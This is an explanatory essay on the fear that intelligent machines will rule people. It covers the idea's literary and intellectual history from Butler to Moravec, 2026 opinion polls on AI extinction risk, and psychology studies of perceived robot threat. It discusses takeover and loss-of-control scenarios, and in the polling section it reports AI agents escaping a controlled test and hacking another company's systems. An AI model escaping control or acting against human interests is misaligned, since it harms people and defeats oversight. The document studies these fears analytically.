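# The fear that intelligent machines will come to rule people, and the gorilla argument for it

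## What the fear claims and where it came from

The fear, in its ordinary form, is that intelligent machines will outgrow people in intellect and strength, find them useless or dangerous, and take over. People were publishing versions of it in the 1860s, about eighty years before the first electronic computers.

The best-known version of the fear comes from the *Terminator* films, in which an AI gains control of military systems and starts a nuclear war to wipe out humanity. In a quieter version, machines do every job better and more cheaply than people, and most people become obsolete. Billy J. Stratton, a professor of English at the University of Denver, describes both versions in an essay that NDTV republished, but doubts them. He wonders whether popular culture has swayed the people who raise the alarm, and he thinks people should worry more about the companies and rich individuals who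 own the machines.

### Four claims in one

Said quickly, the fear sounds like a single prediction. It contains four, and a person can accept some of them and reject the rest:

1. Machines will surpass people in mind and body.
2. The more intelligent party gains the power to decide the other's future.
3. The machines will have a reason to use that power against people.
4. People will be unable to prevent it.

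Someone who accepts only that machines will become more intelligent than people expects them to remain tools, as calculators have. Someone who also thinks that greater intelligence brings power, but sees no reason for the machines to use that power against people, expects humanity to survive for as long as the machines allow it, perhaps in great comfort.

The claim about power is separate from the claim about prevention. Even if intelligence generally brings power over the less intelligent, people might be an exception. Unlike horses, which did not design their riders, people design the machines, can see the danger coming and can decide what to connect the machines to.

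The full fear requires all four claims to be true, so modest doubts about each add up to a large doubt about the whole. As an illustration, someone who gave each claim an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would give the full story about a 41% chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). A milder conclusion is that people lose the final say over their future, whatever happens to them afterwards. This doesn't require the machines to have any reason to act against people, so it is at least as probable as the full story. Much of the disagreement about "AI takeover" comes from people arguing about different conclusions.

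### Intelligence, superintelligence, domination

Intelligence here means the ability to reach goals. A chess program has some of it in one narrow domain, while a person who can plan a harvest and win over a hostile neighbour has it in many. The definition doesn't include consciousness, nor does it include wisdom or good character, which people often count as part of intelligence in everyday speech. It also doesn't specify which goals an intelligent agent has. The physicist Stephen Hawking based his warning on this point. NDTV quotes him as saying that a superintelligent AI would be "extremely good at accomplishing its goals", and that people would be in trouble if those goals did not match their own.

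A superintelligence is a machine that does much better than the best humans at nearly every kind of thinking. A machine that beats everybody at chess, or even at mathematics, is not a superintelligence if it plans badly or cannot tell when someone is deceiving it.

One party dominates another when it decides the other's future without needing its consent, whether or not it intends harm. A ruler who asks his subjects' opinion but goes ahead whenever they say no still dominates them. By this definition parents dominate small children, which few people object to, because the parents mostly mean well and the children grow up. The fear is that machines would dominate adult humans in an arrangement they would not grow out of.

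So domination does not require hatred. A dog's owner decides where it lives, what it eats and whether it breeds, and may love it. A contractor who digs up a hedge full of nests to widen a road has nothing against birds. Hawking's warning is like the second case, in which a machine pursues some other goal and people happen to be in the way or own something it could use. Films about malevolent robots therefore assume more than the fear requires, and showing that a machine could never feel malice would not prove the fear unfounded.

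### From kindly masters to exterminators

Samuel Butler, an English writer then farming sheep in New Zealand, set out nearly the whole idea in June 1863, in a letter to the Christchurch newspaper *The Press* titled *Darwin Among the Machines*. Butler applied Darwin's *Origin of Species*, published less than four years earlier, to machines. He thought they had developed from the simple lever to the machinery of the *Great Eastern*, the giant steamship of the day, far faster than anything in the animal or vegetable kingdoms. In his account, usefulness to people shaped machines as natural selection shaped living things. He described the pocket watch as the small, refined descendant of the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century, and suggested that clocks might one day become extinct, as the prehistoric reptiles had.

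Butler concluded from this that people were creating their own successors. They were giving machines a self-regulating power "which will be to them what intellect has been to the human race". He assumed that because intellect let people rule, the machines' equivalent of it will let machines rule. He offers no argument for this step, saying only that no truly philosophic mind could question that machines will one day hold supremacy over the world.

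Butler's machines bear people no ill will, though, and feel no jealousy or avarice. People will be to them what horses and dogs are to people, and will probably be better off than in their present "wild state". He expected the machines to be kind because they depend on people to feed them, mend them and, above all, make new ones. He recognized that this dependence would last only until machines could reproduce on their own. Machinery already helped to make machinery, but he thought that point was very remote.

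Butler is evasive about whether people could prevent any of this. He calls for the immediate destruction of every machine, then adds that if anyone thinks this impossible, the impossibility proves that human servitude has already begun. This is a poor argument, because people may refuse to destroy their machines simply because they like what the machines do for them, which doesn't make them slaves. The letter is also at least half a joke (it includes a remark about the fertile union of two steam engines), so it shouldn't be taken too seriously as a forecast. Butler asserts that machines will surpass people and that supremacy will follow, but he says they will have no reason to be hostile, and he asserts human helplessness only conditionally.

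The kindness in earlier accounts is missing from the play that gave the world the word "robot". Karel Čapek wrote *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* in 1920, and it opened in Prague early the next year, according to Seton Hill University's page on the play. In the English stage version (Čapek, 1923), the Robots are living workers made of artificial flesh, designed by an engineer who left out whatever in the human body did not help it to work. One Robot replaces two and a half workmen and costs three-quarters of a cent an hour, including food. Over ten years, American workers riot against the Robots, governments give the Robots guns, and human births stop. The factory's head physiologist explains the lack of births by saying, "People are becoming superfluous".

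The same physiologist has given a Robot named Radius a better brain than people have, and Radius announces that he wants to be master over people. Soon afterwards the Robots of the world issue a manifesto that contains both parts of the ordinary fear, that machines will see people as useless and as the enemy. In it they declare themselves stronger and more intelligent than man, call him a parasite, and order his extermination, with instructions to spare the factories and get back to work.

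Čapek's play therefore contains all four claims, but its link between intelligence and power is weaker than it looks. While the Robots surround the house, the managers inside argue about what went wrong. The physiologist blames himself for altering the temperament of some Robots. The business manager learns that he altered a few hundred, calculates that this is one for every million of the old kind, and dismisses it as of no consequence. He blames "the number" of Robots instead. A colleague has already estimated that Robots outnumber people by at least a thousand to one. The Robots also have weapons that governments gave them, so a reader could expect them to win even if they weren't clever.

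The reasons people fail to prevent the disaster are just as easy to understand. Universities petition for limits on production, but the shareholders refuse and the governments want bigger armies.

The play also casts some doubt on Butler's reassurance. The Robots cannot reproduce without old Rossum's manuscript, and the managers count on this to save them. But the manager's wife has burned it, and the Robots discover that they will die out within twenty years only after they have killed everyone except one builder. Dependence protects the weaker party only if the stronger one knows about it in time and acts on it. This is a point about Butler's argument, not evidence about real machines. Seton Hill University records that Čapek, responding to critics who focused on the Robots, said he was "much more interested in men than in Robots". His Robots also seem to have learned their motive from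 people. When asked why they killed mankind, the Robot Radius answers that anyone who wants to be human must slaughter and dominate, and recommends reading history.

### A safeguard, and a remark on the radio

Isaac Asimov, who started publishing robot stories around 1940, called the dread of such uprisings the "Frankenstein complex", after the scientist whose creature turns on him. He treated it largely as a prejudice. In his story "Runaround", he set out the Three Laws of Robotics, which his fictional engineers build into every robot. The most important law forbids a robot to harm a human being. Asimov accepts that machines may surpass humans, but he removes the machines' reason to act against them. In his story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), however, machines that manage the world economy apply the rule against harm to humanity as a whole, and they quietly push aside the people who oppose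 them. The machines act without hatred and most people live well, but humans are no longer in control. This is domination in the sense defined above, and it results from the rule that was meant to make robots safe.

The mathematician Alan Turing raised the prospect outside fiction in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), written for a BBC radio discussion programme from Manchester. He said that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with one another. People would therefore have to expect the machines to take control at some stage, he argued, as in *Erewhon*, the novel in which Butler had developed the idea from his letter.

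Turing's two reasons explain how machines might get ahead and stay ahead, but he connects getting ahead to taking control only with the word "therefore". He doesn't say why machines would act against people or why nobody would stop them. It may be a mistake to examine the remark too strictly, because *Irony with a Point*, a scholarly paper on Turing and his intelligent machine, places it in a passage about feelings, particularly those of intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs to machines.

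### Losing control without a fight

Bill Joy, a computer scientist and co-founder of Sun Microsystems, brought the fear to a wide technical readership with *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an essay in *Wired* magazine. Joy had built software for twenty-five years without feeling that he was designing an intelligent machine. He changed his mind because he came to expect that by 2030 computers would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. He also thought it only a small step from an intelligent robot to a robot species that makes copies of itself. In the essay, Joy mostly assumes that enough computing power will produce intelligence.

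The most careful passage in Joy's essay is a quotation from Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs killed three people over seventeen years. Joy found Kaczynski repellent but saw some merit in this piece of reasoning. Kaczynski supposes that machines can do everything better than people, and that people let them make more and more decisions because the machines' decisions turn out better. He does not suppose that the machines seize power or that people knowingly hand it over. In time, the decisions that keep society running become too complex for any human to make, and switching the machines off "would amount to suicide".

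Butler's letter ends weakly because it infers servitude from people's unwillingness to give up their machines. Kaczynski fixes this by describing how a choice that is free at first could stop being free. He claims people would lose the power to decide and be unable to take it back. He expressly refuses to guess how the machines would behave, so he gives no reason why they would act against people.

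Kaczynski also considers the case in which people keep control of the machines. He argues that a tiny elite would then hold them, no longer need anyone else's labour, and perhaps exterminate everybody else or keep them as contented "domestic animals". This is close to Stratton's worry about owners. The fear that people will use machines to rule other people differs from the fear that machines themselves will rule, and it would remain even if machines obeyed their owners perfectly.

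Joy found a harsher view in the work of the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote that biological species "almost never survive encounters with superior competitors". Moravec's example is South America, where placental mammals from the north displaced almost all the marsupials within a few thousand years after the Panama isthmus joined the continents. He argued that robotic industries would do the same to people in a completely free market. As the industries competed with one another for matter, energy and space, they would drive prices beyond what people could afford, and people would die out even though the robots were not trying to harm them. He allowed that governments could delay this, perhaps for a long time, by taxing the robots' output to support human populations. Joy wrote to urge caution, so he presumably thought prevention was possible.

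Moravec wrote that placental mammals won because they had slightly more effective metabolisms, reproductive systems and nervous systems, so brains were only part of their advantage. The computer scientist Stuart Russell later made a version of the argument that rests entirely on intelligence, comparing people with gorillas.

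## How many people hold the fear, and in what form

Most American adults say they are concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but far fewer expect it to end humanity. In polls from 2026, the share who hold some version of the fear ranges from 17% to 73%, and much of that variation is probably because the pollsters asked different questions.

### The polls of September 2026

Reuters and Ipsos polled 1,277 American adults online at an unusual time, the four days ending on 20 September 2026. Over the summer, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. Then a researcher at Anthropic, a rival AI company, had publicly quit because he feared that AI could wipe out humanity. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 69% of respondents had followed the news that AI companies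 were calling for a slowdown, so most answered with recent warnings in mind.

The highest figure for concern about human survival comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, released on 30 September 2026. It found that 38% of adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Another 14% were not so concerned, and 11% were not concerned at all.

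Public First, a London polling firm, asked 2,064 adults online for *Politico* between 13 and 15 September about the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. 17% called it "almost certain", 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. Together these make 63%, which The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) rounds up to about two-thirds. The margin of error was 2.2 percentage points.

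In the same poll, 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Donald Trump's voters. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that 26% of Harris voters and 17% of Trump voters chose "significant", which accounts for most of the gap. In each group, 17% chose "almost certain".

YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults for CBS News between 16 and 18 September. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most of them worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and that even more of them worried that people would use the models to harm others. Harming people covers much more than destroying humanity, since a single fatal accident would count.

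Reuters and Ipsos also found 73%, as Quinnipiac did, but their respondents had a different worry, that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. Such harm would include mass unemployment, so a person could share this worry without ever having thought about extinction.

### Being concerned and expecting the worst

Quinnipiac's 73% is the share of Americans who are concerned, not the share who believe machines will take over. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% has good reason both to be concerned about it and to expect that it won't happen, just as people insure their houses against fire without expecting one. Quinnipiac's wording also makes concern especially easy to express, because it covers anything that "could potentially threaten" survival.

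The scale in the *Politico* poll mixes a forecast ("almost certain") with descriptions of the size of a risk ("significant" and "moderate"). Respondents had to decide for themselves how large a risk those descriptions meant, so one person may have chosen "moderate" for a 3% risk and another for a 40% risk.

Two other American polls asked whether the outcome was likely, and got different results. Android Central, a technology site, reported a poll in which 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that "AI will destroy humanity". The magazine *The Argument* polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, and 27% said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Registered voters differ from adults as a whole, and the answer "somewhat likely" can attract people who are only half persuaded. It's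 hard to say how much of the gap these differences explain.

| What respondents said | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| At least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% | The Express Tribune |
| Somewhat or very likely that AI will destroy humanity | 53% | Android Central |
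| Likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI | 27% | Jain |
| Almost certain that AI will destroy humanity | 17% | The Express Tribune |
| AI is one of my two top issues | 6% | Jain |

The last row comes from asking people to rank issues rather than rate them. Someone who can name only two issues may have to leave out others they consider serious. In *The Argument*'s poll, 25% of voters thought AI would probably end humanity but did not list it as a top issue. About 2% thought so and did list it, which is roughly one in fourteen of all those who thought extinction likely. Among all voters, 6% listed AI, or about one in seventeen. So people who thought AI would probably end humanity were hardly more likely than voters overall to name it as a top issue, although rounding makes this comparison rough.

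This suggests that many voters hold the belief without much conviction. Jain concludes that they don't care, but that goes too far, because they may think the danger is decades away or that no politician can do much about it.

Specialists, too, can find an AI catastrophe plausible and still expect a good outcome. Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the news outlet Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers who had published or contributed to papers on AI. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 30.4% found it very plausible that an AI able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3% found it somewhat plausible. Yet 48.5% expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be fairly good or very good, and only 29.1% expected it to be bad. The sample is too small to represent the field.

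### Losing control

Few pollsters ask separately about the fear that machines will rule people and the milder conclusion that people will lose the final say over their future, but the poll that Android Central reported comes close. In it, 64% thought it likely that AI would be able to do any intellectual task a human can, 63% that it would become too advanced for humans to control, and 53% that it would destroy humanity.

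The order makes sense, because losing control is easier to believe in than destruction, but the numbers fall surprisingly little. The first two figures are almost the same, which might mean that people expect a machine that could match human thinking to escape human control almost automatically. However, the totals don't show whether the same people gave both answers. In the same poll, 60% thought AI was likely to help solve problems such as cancer and climate change, so at least 13% of respondents expected AI both to help in this way and to destroy humanity.

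Bryson Gillette, an American communications firm, asked about control more directly. At the end of September 2026 it surveyed 1,000 registered voters about AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion, which is close to the usual meaning of superintelligence. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 61% believed humans would keep little or no control over such a system if companies built it, and 58% opposed building it. The question about control asked voters to suppose that the system had been built, so it doesn't measure how many expect anyone to build one.

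A Russian poll produced a similar figure. The research company Russian Field and the science site Naked Science surveyed 1,800 adults online between 3 and 6 November 2026, asking whether fears that AI's further development could escape human control were founded or exaggerated. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) reports that 18% called the fears definitely founded, 41% called them rather founded, 31% thought them exaggerated and 10% could not say. The newspaper gives the total for the first two groups as more than 60%, but they add up to 59%.

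Questions about losing control drew agreement from 63%, 61% and 59% of respondents, while results for questions about destruction or extinction varied widely. The similarity of the three figures may be partly luck, because one question was about what was likely, another about what would follow if a machine existed, and the third about whether a fear was founded. Still, the figures are some evidence that the milder conclusion is the one a majority holds. However, "losing control" could mean that machines decide humanity's future, or only that they cause damage before somebody switches them off.

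Among Russians, 68% of those over 60 called the fears founded, against 49% of those aged 18 to 29. In the United States the pattern may run the other way. The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC found more concern among people under 30 than among people of 60 or older, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The American question was about the speed of AI's development, so the two results are not strictly comparable, but they count against the idea that fear of AI is simply older people's unease with new technology.

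### Owners, jobs and uprisings

When Quinnipiac asked people to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. CBS News found the same order. A majority therefore worries more about the people who control the machines, which is roughly where Billy Stratton and Theodore Kaczynski placed some of the danger. The share who fear the machines themselves may be higher than 33%, since people who chose human misuse may fear both.

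Many Americans also think that AI companies have bad intentions. In a survey published by CBS News (2026), YouGov asked 2,064 adults about a list of possible motives between 13 and 15 May 2026. It found that 78% thought AI companies were trying to replace human workers, and the same share thought they were trying to give themselves more power. But 71% also thought the companies were trying to make scientific and medical advances. When asked about jobs in the United States, 65% expected AI to reduce the number available and 18% expected it to increase the number.

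The fear of losing a job to a machine is narrower than the fear of being useless to machines that rule, but the two often appear together. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted the government to prioritize protecting workers. One respondent, Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, worried mainly about losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also brought up *The Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody".

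Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who study how people imagine AI, offered a way to sort these worries in 2019. They examined 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and found four fears, each attached to a hope:

- Inhumanity is the fear of losing one's identity, and it goes with the hope of a much longer life.
- Obsolescence, the fear of becoming redundant, goes with the hope of a life free from work.
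- Alienation means that people no longer need one another, because machines satisfy their desires so well.
- Uprising is the fear that AI turns against people. The hope beside it is dominance, or using AI to gain power over others.

The ordinary fear that machines will find people useless or dangerous combines the fears of obsolescence and uprising. The scheme's most interesting pairing is uprising with dominance, because a weapon strong enough to defeat an enemy is also the kind its owner would least want to lose control of.

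Cave and Dihal, with Kate Coughlan, then surveyed 1,078 people in Britain about all eight hopes and fears. Their survey is the closest thing to a direct test of whether people fear being made redundant or overthrown. Only two of the eight, an easier life and a longer one, drew more excitement than concern. Respondents were most familiar with ideas about automation, followed by the idea that AI would become more powerful than people. Both fears were therefore well established among the British public before ChatGPT existed. However, respondents' concern about a story they had just read does not mean they expected it to come true.

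*The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025) also recorded fears about jobs and control, collected from the American public through an interactive platform. In each of two groups with different levels of AI knowledge, 22 people worried about reduced job opportunities. Among the most fearful participants, 15 named "AI becoming uncontrollable". The counts are too small to say which fear is more common.

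### Two studies that seem to disagree

*Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026), published in March 2026 on the psychology news site PsyPost, described a study in which most participants disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world". Six months later Quinnipiac found what looks like the opposite, with 73% of Americans concerned about human survival.

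The difference in dates explains most of the conflict. *P(doom) versus AI optimism*, by Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano, used answers collected in June 2023, seven months after ChatGPT came out. The headline's "new research" was therefore more than three years older than the September polls.

The sample was also smaller and of a different kind. Guingrich and Graziano recruited 402 people through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Unlike in most surveys, they randomly assigned some participants to chat with ChatGPT, Replika or Anima for at least ten minutes before answering. Worrying that AI *will* take over the world is also a stronger statement than being somewhat concerned that it could threaten survival. To separate the effect of time from that of wording, someone would have to put the 2023 statements to a similar sample now.

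Gallup (2026) found that Americans' attitudes toward AI improved for two years before cooling in 2026, most sharply among young adults, so alarm did not rise steadily from 2023 to 2026.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of catastrophe distracts people from the harm that AI already does. In three online experiments run at the University of Zurich, a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, or described possible benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but did not reduce their worry about present harms.

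Participants were much more worried about present harms than about a catastrophe, including those who had just read that AI might end the world. Neuroscience News reported the finding under the headline *People Worry More About Today’s AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes*. The finding is about which harms worry people more, so they may still fear a takeover. Someone who is very worried about biased decisions and lost jobs and somewhat worried about extinction would fit both the Zurich result and Quinnipiac's 73%.

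The experiments suggest that a few headlines can raise concern about catastrophe, so weeks of front-page warnings probably raised it in the polls of September 2026 too. Some of that concern may fade when the news does, though how long a headline's effect lasts is a separate question. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI systems as if they were human, accepts the result on distraction for individuals but leaves open whether talk of catastrophe diverts the attention of governments and funders.

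### What lies behind the answers

Pollsters seldom ask people why they expect a takeover. Someone who has followed the gorilla argument, someone who distrusts technology companies and someone who watched *The Terminator* last week can all give the same answer. Theusch, a truck driver, mentioned a film, but one person's remark can't show that films cause the fear, and psychologists have had to use experiments to find out what makes a machine seem threatening.

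Some of the fear people express may have little to do with machines. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest, according to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026). By August 2026, confidence had fallen to 44% among Democrats and risen to 56% among Republicans, although it had barely moved overall. In between, Donald Trump had replaced Joe Biden as president, and his administration favours fast development, so many people's answers probably reflected their view of who is in charge of AI.

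Across the countries compared in *Conditional Values* (2026), believing that science and technology bring benefits predicted people's opinion of AI more consistently than any other attitude. That analysis concerned AI in general, and views about a takeover might differ. But it suggests that some respondents answer from a broad optimism or pessimism, without a particular view about what intelligent machines would do.

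The polls also cannot show whether the fear is justified. Few respondents have studied how AI systems behave, and many may be relying on people who have. In the *Politico* poll, about half of respondents thought that the AI leaders who warn of human extinction sincerely believe it, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. To the extent that the public is trusting those leaders, its answers add nothing to the evidence the leaders have.

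## The view that the fear comes from human psychology and stories

People told stories about artificial servants turning on their makers long before anyone could build a thinking machine. In one old legend, the golem, a man made of river clay and brought to life by magic, rebels, as Frankenstein's creature does. In *The real reason we're afraid of robots*, published in Gulf News, Iris Berent, a professor of psychology at Northeastern University, draws on such tales to argue that the fear of AI comes from the human mind and not from AI itself.

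Experiments show that a robot can seem more dangerous because of details that have little to do with its power, such as hair and skin. This is better evidence for the view than old stories alone, which make a weak case because people also imagined flying machines centuries before they had any.

### Threats to safety and threats to uniqueness

Much of this research borrows from the study of prejudice between ethnic and national groups, and treats robots as another group of outsiders. Psychologists in that field distinguish two kinds of perceived threat: realistic threats, to a group's jobs, safety or resources, and identity threats, to what makes the group distinct, in this case human uniqueness. A driver who expects a self-driving truck to take his job perceives a realistic threat. A painter whose pictures still sell, but who is dismayed that a machine can paint at all, perceives an identity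 threat.

A takeover by machines would be the most extreme kind of realistic threat. But if people don't separate the two feelings, they might feel endangered by a machine mainly because it resembles them.

Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues (2016), in *The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat*, tested how a robot's looks and abilities combine to affect how threatening it seems. They showed 311 American adults a four-minute documentary-style video that included an interview with one of two robots. Geminoid HI-2 is an android with hair, skin and clothes, modelled on its engineer. NAO is a humanoid robot that has a human shape but that nobody would mistake for a person. Both robots gave the same interview. In half of the videos, the robot and the narrator claimed that the new generation of robots could outperform people at weightlifting, tennis,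 chess and problem-solving. In the other half, they claimed only that robots could do these things.

Participants then rated statements about robots in general on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). One statement on realistic threat was that robots "pose a direct threat to human safety and wellbeing". The average scores were:

| What the video claimed | Kind of threat | After seeing the android | After seeing the humanoid |
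|---|---|---|---|
| Robots outperform people | Realistic | 4.88 | 4.25 |
| Robots outperform people | Identity | 4.56 | 3.65 |
| Robots can do the same tasks | Realistic | 4.33 | 4.49 |
| Robots can do the same tasks | Identity | 3.87 | 3.74 |

When the video claimed that robots were better than people, realistic threat scores were 0.63 points higher for the android than for the humanoid, or about half a standard deviation, and identity threat scores were 0.91 points higher. Without that claim, the robot's looks made no significant difference. The interaction between looks and ability accounted for only about 2% of the variation in people's answers (η² = .02).

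Yogeeswaran and colleagues were surprised to find that the claim of superior ability had no effect by itself. People who saw NAO felt no more threatened when told that robots could beat them than when told that robots could play the same games. This counts against the view that the public infers machine power from machine ability. Someone reasoning that way should worry about NAO too, since looking less human doesn't make a robot worse at chess. One possible reply, which the researchers raise, is that people assume a less humanlike robot remains under human control. In that case the reaction would be about control after all, though appearance is a poor clue to it.

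### Robots that could pass for people

*Blurring human-machine distinctions* (Ferrari, Paladino and Jetten, 2016) compares androids to impostors. Groups tend to react harshly to outsiders who pass themselves off as members, because impostors blur the line between the group and everyone else. A convincing android might provoke the same reaction, even without any intent to deceive.

In their first study, 182 people each saw photographs of a mechanical robot, a humanoid or an android, then rated four statements about the damage it could do, including "I think the robot will soon control humans". Androids scored 3.23 on average, humanoids 2.62 and mechanical robots 2.19, on a scale where 4 meant neither agreeing nor disagreeing. Androids worried people most, but even the people who saw them leaned towards disagreeing with the statements on average.

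Ferrari and colleagues also asked how human the robot looked and how much of a mind it seemed to have. How human the robots looked statistically accounted for the differences in perceived damage, but the feelings people attributed to them did not. In a second study, 51 psychology students, 49 of them women, rated all three types. Androids seemed to blur the boundary between people and machines the most, and this blurring accounted for the greater damage participants expected from them.

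This kind of analysis is weaker because the same people answered all the questions in one sitting, so somebody who simply disliked a robot might have given it high ratings for both blurring and damage. The photographs can show that androids cause more concern than mechanical robots do, but they give less support to the proposed explanation.

*I, Robot* (Müller, Gao and colleagues, 2021) found the same pattern in three studies with 55, 60 and 67 participants, most of them young women at university. In nearly every comparison between types of robot, a more human appearance was associated with a more blurred boundary between people and machines, which in turn was associated with greater expected damage.

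They also added a fuller test of mind perception, meaning the mental abilities that people attribute to someone or something. *Mind Reading Machines* (Grundke, Stein and Appel, 2024) explains that psychologists commonly divide these abilities into agency, which covers planning, memory and self-control, and experience, which covers emotion and consciousness. It also cites a finding that by age nine, children rate robots as more or less scary depending on how humanlike they think the robots' minds are.

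Müller and colleagues could not establish that a perceived mind blurs the boundary as a human face does. Perceived mind helped to explain the blurring in one of six comparisons in one study, which they say could be chance, and in three of six in the next. Robots that seemed to have more of a mind tended to seem more damaging, but not consistently. The researchers suspect that participants looking at a photograph may have been unable to imagine that the robot had a mind.

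Dislike of lifelike robots explains little of the alarm in the polls of September 2026, because the AI agents in the news that summer were software and had no faces. It could still affect how people picture a takeover.

### Machines that act on their own

Software as well as robots can be autonomous, meaning able to act without instructions. In *Can we control it?*, Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017) showed Americans a video of robots doing various tasks. They told some participants that the robots were autonomous and could disregard human commands, and others that the robots could only follow commands. Participants who were told the robots were autonomous saw robots in general as a greater threat, both to safety and resources and to human identity, and were more opposed to robotics research. The perceived threat to safety and resources often explained that opposition better than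 the perceived threat to identity did.

This result supports the sceptic's view less than the android case does. A robot that can disregard commands is harder to control than one that can't, so the participants' fear was a response to a feature of the machine that matters.

A larger set of experiments separates autonomy from sentience, the capacity to sense and feel. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) described an imaginary office assistant called Corion to 2,702 American adults in four experiments. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to select favorable results afterwards. The autonomous version of Corion switches itself on when a breeze cools the room, drops its calculations and decides to read about wind and heat instead. The sentient version feels intense pleasure at the breeze. Participants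 then rated whether AI in general was harmful, for example to future generations.

Autonomy raised perceived harm slightly in all three experiments that varied it. In the smallest, with 254 participants, it raised perceived harm by 0.28 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*). It accounted for about 1% of the variation in answers in the experiment with 741 participants, and about 0.3% in the one with 1,451. Sentience raised perceived harm by 0.32 standard deviations in one experiment, but had no effect in the two larger experiments, which tested both qualities together. The evidence that autonomy threatens people more than sentience does therefore comes mostly from those two larger experiments.

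Participants in the first experiment rated the autonomous Corion's autonomy at about 75 out of 100, against 12 for the other version, so the small effects weren't due to their missing the difference. Autonomy raised participants' concern, but it didn't increase support for bans on advanced AI in any of the experiments. Corion may have seemed less frightening because, in every version of the story, its boss blames it for a mistake and makes it work overtime.

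*Suspicious of AI?* (2025) examines a belief closer to the fear of domination, that AI, or authorities using it, will oppress humanity. The paper calls this a conspiracy belief. Across four studies with 1,897 participants, people held it more strongly when they thought of AI as highly autonomous and when they saw little interdependence between people and AI. Three of the studies were experiments that varied these two qualities, and the last experiment included 397 people in China and 400 in the United States. Samuel Butler also thought interdependence mattered, since he expected machines to treat people kindly for as long as the machines needed them. The participants seem to have reasoned similarly rather than reacted by reflex.

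### Matter that thinks

Berent offers a deeper explanation for the fear than machines' looks or autonomy. People expect a ball to move only when something touches it, but they are not surprised when a man gets up from the couch and walks to the refrigerator, because they explain his movement by what he wants. Berent argues that this habit makes people feel that thinking is free of the limits on physical things, whatever they have learned about brains. Dualism is the philosophical term for the belief that mind and matter are entirely distinct.

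A thinking machine breaks the rule because it is made of metal and plastic yet acts on information. According to Berent, people find this disturbing and would rather distort the facts than give up their belief in the rule, so they credit the machine with an immaterial mind and a will of its own. They then mistake their own fear for a sign that the machine means harm, and come to see it as a rebel rather than a faithful servant.

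Corion fits this account quite well, because a computer that switches itself on resembles a ball that starts rolling by itself. But the account poorly explains how people reacted to the photographs of robots. If people were disturbed by a mind in the wrong kind of body, the robots should have alarmed them by seeming to have minds, but Ferrari's team found that the robots' looks mattered instead.

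Psychologists also dispute whether people are natural dualists. Barrett and colleagues (2021) ran what they call a strong test of the idea and concluded that people can think as dualists but by default judge that mental states end when the body dies. But Hibbert (2022), in *Research shows idea that mind and body are separate is natural*, reports a study by Berent and Rachel Theodore in which autistic people were more likely than others to see body and mind as one. Berent takes this as evidence that dualism comes naturally to most people and is not only a product of culture. The finding also suggests a way to test her explanation of the fear. If she is right, autistic people should be less afraid of thinking machines, other things being equal.

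Berent describes the bias as "soft". She says in *How to tell a dualist?* that it competes with the intuition that a person's innate essence lies in the body, and that people's sense of who they are may contradict itself. A soft and disputed bias might still contribute to the fear, but it seems a weak basis for explaining all of it.

### The machine apocalypse

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion at Manhattan College, found the same division between mind and matter among people who look forward to intelligent machines. In his account, their vision of the future has the structure of Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world, such as the Book of Revelation. *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019), in the journal *Zygon*, summarizes what he calls "Apocalyptic AI."

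Believers divide the world into mind and body, or software and hardware. They feel alienated because biological minds learn slowly and bodies die. They expect a glorious new world of computation to end this alienation, and to live in it themselves by uploading their minds into machines. The order of events also resembles that in Revelation, where Jesus reigns on Earth for a thousand years before its final destruction. In the technological version, machines create a paradise on Earth before they displace biological life.

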